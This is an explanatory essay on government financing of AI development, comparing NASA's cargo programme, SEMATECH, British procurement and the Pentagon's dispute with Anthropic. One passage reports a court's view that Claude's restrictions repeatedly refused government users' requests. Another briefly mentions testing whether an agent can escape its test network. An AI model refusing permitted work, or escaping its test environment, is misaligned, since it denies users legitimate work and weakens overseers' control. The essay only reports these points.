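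Investors usually want to be paid for taking risks, which makes the success-only offer more expensive than the table shows. If they demand an average profit equal to 10% of the most they could lose, the success payment must rise to about $967 million, and the government's expected cost becomes $290 million. If the government pays $125 million in advance, its expected cost is about $278 million.

The success-only offer has a different advantage. It deters companies that privately doubt their chances, which they usually know better than officials do. Suppose a company tells the government that its chance of success is 30% but privately believes it is 10%. If the government pays only on success, the company expects to lose $267 million and doesn't apply. It also turns down the two offers with partial advance payment, under which it expects to lose $183 million or $100 million. But if the government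 reimburses all costs, the company expects to gain $50 million and applies. A programme that reimburses all costs therefore needs experts who can judge the proposals, while one that pays for results can rely more on the companies' own judgement.

Officials still have to guess a product's commercial value before they can tell whether their money makes a difference, because a company whose successful products were worth $1,333 million to other customers would break even with no public payment. A minister who pays $833 million for a project that cost $400 million will also face accusations of waste, even though the price was fair given that seven in ten such projects fail.

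### NASA's commercial cargo programme

NASA needed a replacement for the Space Shuttle, so it used its "other transactions" power to pay companies as they met milestones. In 2006 it agreed to pay SpaceX up to $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler up to $207 million to develop vehicles that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. The companies had to raise the rest of the money themselves.

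Rocketplane Kistler completed its early milestones but then could not raise enough private capital. NASA ended their agreement in October 2007, after paying the company about $32 million, less than a sixth of what it had promised. Because raising private money was itself a milestone, the problem became obvious before the company had built much. In early 2008, NASA gave a new agreement worth $170 million to Orbital Sciences.

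Fixed payments don't completely protect a government from delays and extra costs when it badly needs the result. SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the International Space Station in May 2012 and Orbital's Cygnus in September 2013, both years later than the companies had first planned. NASA also added milestones and money along the way, which brought its payments to $396 million for SpaceX and $288 million for Orbital.

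Even so, the programme was cheap. By NASA's standard cost model, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost about $4 billion under the agency's usual methods. SpaceX reported spending about $300 million. The saving was probably large, but its true size is uncertain because NASA never built the rocket itself.

Advance orders from NASA gave the companies another reason to invest. In December 2008, before either company's new rocket had flown, NASA ordered 12 cargo deliveries from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion. These orders were worth about five times the development payments and helped both companies raise private money.

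A government could copy much of this for AI. It could back two or more companies, require private investment, drop any company that misses a milestone and order the finished product in advance. But NASA could easily check whether the cargo had arrived, and it was the obvious first customer for SpaceX, a small company that badly needed one in 2006. The companies with the best AI models in 2026 don't need a first customer, so this approach suits smaller companies and specialised products better than a general frontier model.

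### SEMATECH and research among rivals

Some work would help every company in an industry but is not worth funding alone. In 1987, when Japanese firms were taking over the computer chip market, 14 American chipmakers set up SEMATECH, a joint research organisation in Texas. The government contributed about $100 million a year through DARPA, and the members together roughly matched it. A 1984 law had already reduced the antitrust penalties companies risked by doing research together.

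SEMATECH's members had planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but they competed on these trade secrets and few wanted to reveal them. SEMATECH soon spent most of its effort on the American suppliers that made the industry's equipment. Better equipment helped all the members, and none had to tell the others how it made its chips.

American chipmakers regained the lead in world sales in the early 1990s, and SEMATECH's supporters gave the consortium some of the credit. Intel's enormous processor sales also contributed, as did South Korean companies taking the memory market from Japan. Three members had left SEMATECH by 1993, some complaining that it helped equipment suppliers more than it helped them.

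Economists disagree about what the public money achieved. In a 1996 study, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chipmakers and estimated that the consortium reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year. This may be because companies had stopped paying separately for the same experiments. If so, the members were saving more than the whole organisation cost and could have funded it without a subsidy. Other economists have questioned the estimate, since the members were larger than the firms in the comparison and might have changed their spending anyway. SEMATECH gave up federal funding after 1996 and continued on its members' money.

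SEMATECH's early change of plan may be the most useful part of its history for AI. OpenAI and Google are unlikely to show each other how they train their best models, but they might share methods of protecting weights, detecting a sabotaged model or testing whether an agent can escape from its test network. Every AI company needs such methods, and an accident or theft at one can lead to restrictions on the rest. Government permission for competitors to cooperate may matter more here than government money.

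### Britain's first contracts

Britain's £180 million Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Programme makes the government an early customer for small British companies. The government announced the first two contracts on 2 December 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Arondite, a defence company with about 80 staff, will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the systems around them. Doubleword will receive £2 million over 18 months to run open-weight models on computers in Britain, and it aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output.

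Companies keep the intellectual property they create. The government gives up little by this if it only wants to use the product, and the rights are valuable to a start-up, whose investors would be unhappy if the state owned its main invention. The government can also benefit, because a company that sells the same product to other customers can spread the cost of improving it. But the taxpayer pays for some of the development and gets no automatic share of a later success. The rights may also leave British hands, because although both winners must do the project's development in Britain, the announcement mentions no restriction on selling the company abroad afterwards.

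The two contracts total £5.1 million, less than 3% of the programme's budget. The next round was due to open on 7 December. The government is paying for demonstrations and hasn't promised to buy the finished products in quantity, so these are not advance purchase commitments. A company that succeeds could still find that no department has budgeted for its product, much as companies in the Alvey Programme had to find their own customers after the research ended. Arondite has an advantage because the Royal Navy already uses its main product.

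Neither company is building a frontier model. Arondite's contract may still improve Britain's position with the companies that are, because a customer that can switch suppliers in a week has less to fear from a price rise or a refusal.

### The Pentagon's agreements

In 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier laboratories: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and the prototypes became the basis of tools that the military now runs on classified networks.

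These sums are too small to explain why the companies took part. They may have expected much larger orders later, wanted influence over military uses of AI, or hoped for goodwill in Washington. Some of their staff and executives probably believe in the work too. The Pentagon got access to models that had cost billions of dollars to develop.

In spring 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, Reuters reported. Anthropic, whose model Claude had already been used on such networks, was not among them.

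### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". When negotiations failed in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had previously reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

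Hegseth applied the label under two different laws in March, and Anthropic challenged both. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. She also blocked Trump's wider ban, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

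On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. They worried that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals the court cited.

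Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation stands until the court rules. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). He complained that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a wider set of uses than the two Anthropic says it refused.

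Each side has a reasonable argument. An elected government is accountable for how it fights wars, and a commander can't rely on a tool whose maker may object halfway through an operation. But a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and Anthropic argues that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. As Lin pointed out, the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Its designation went further by restricting what other companies working for the military could use.

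The government is a small customer of the leading AI companies, but it can influence the choices of thousands of firms that want defence work. That is why the dispute cost Anthropic so much more than the contract was worth. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that figure. Even so, the pressure did not make Anthropic change its terms, and investors bought its shares in November.

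The dispute also caused problems for the Pentagon. It kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the negotiations had failed, because the model was "deeply embedded" in its systems, according to The Washington Post, quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon was still moving its last classified work to other suppliers and expected to finish by October. Replacing one supplier had taken about seven months, in a field where a new leading model appears every few months.

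The Pentagon still faced limits on use after changing suppliers. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However, the contracts' exact wording may leave the Pentagon more freedom than Anthropic's terms did. If the limits are similar, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about who interprets them.

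Anthropic has continued to cooperate with the rest of the government. It signed the White House accord four days after losing in the appeals court. On 1 December it offered its cybersecurity model Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved American public-sector security teams through a government cloud service, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Organisations in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, though Anthropic hasn't published how serious they were or how many have been fixed.

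A moonshot could avoid some of this by settling the permitted uses before it pays for anything. The contract could list the uses the firm refuses and name someone to decide unclear cases. It could also let the government keep running an agreed version of the model for a fixed period if the relationship ends, so neither side could threaten a sudden withdrawal.

### What compulsion can and cannot get

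Days before he labelled Anthropic a risk, Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Lin thought the two measures contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a threat.

It is unclear whether the Act would have worked. Officials wrote its priority rules for goods such as steel and engines. A supplier may reject a priority order if the customer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were regular terms, and that a version of Claude without them was a product it didn't sell. The rules also allow a company to refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and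 hasn't sold in the past two years. That exception might cover an unreleased model, which is the kind the government would most want for a moonshot. The government would dispute these arguments, and no court has decided how the rules apply to a trained model.

Deliberately breaking the priority rules can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a company that earns $90 million a day, but an executive would take the prison sentence seriously.

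Even if the government succeeded in ordering a firm to supply an AI model, it might get less than it wanted. A factory can fill an order for a thousand engines by delivering them, but a model needs continuing work from the people who built it, who adapt it to new tasks, repair its faults and train its successor. In the military contracts Biddle describes, company engineers work closely with the Pentagon, and an order can't make them do their best work.

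Compulsion could also make other companies more secretive. CAISI's tests depend on developers volunteering unreleased models with the safeguards reduced. A company that expected an order to hand over its best system would have a reason to show the government less of it, or to show it later. So far there is little sign of this. Seven companies signed agreements with the Pentagon during its dispute with Anthropic, and some may have been more willing to cooperate after seeing what happened to a company that refused. But Hegseth never carried out his proposal to use the Act, so nobody knows how the industry would react to an order.

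The same Act also gives the government less coercive powers. Title III allows loans and purchase commitments, and IFP wants to use it for data centres whose owners accept strict security. Title VII lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, which can give them a defence against antitrust claims. A government could therefore use one law to finance a secure site, commit to buying what companies develop there and let them share research on protecting it. It could reserve priority orders for equipment such as transformers and turbines, because the manufacturers can fill those orders without having to agree about how anyone will use AI.
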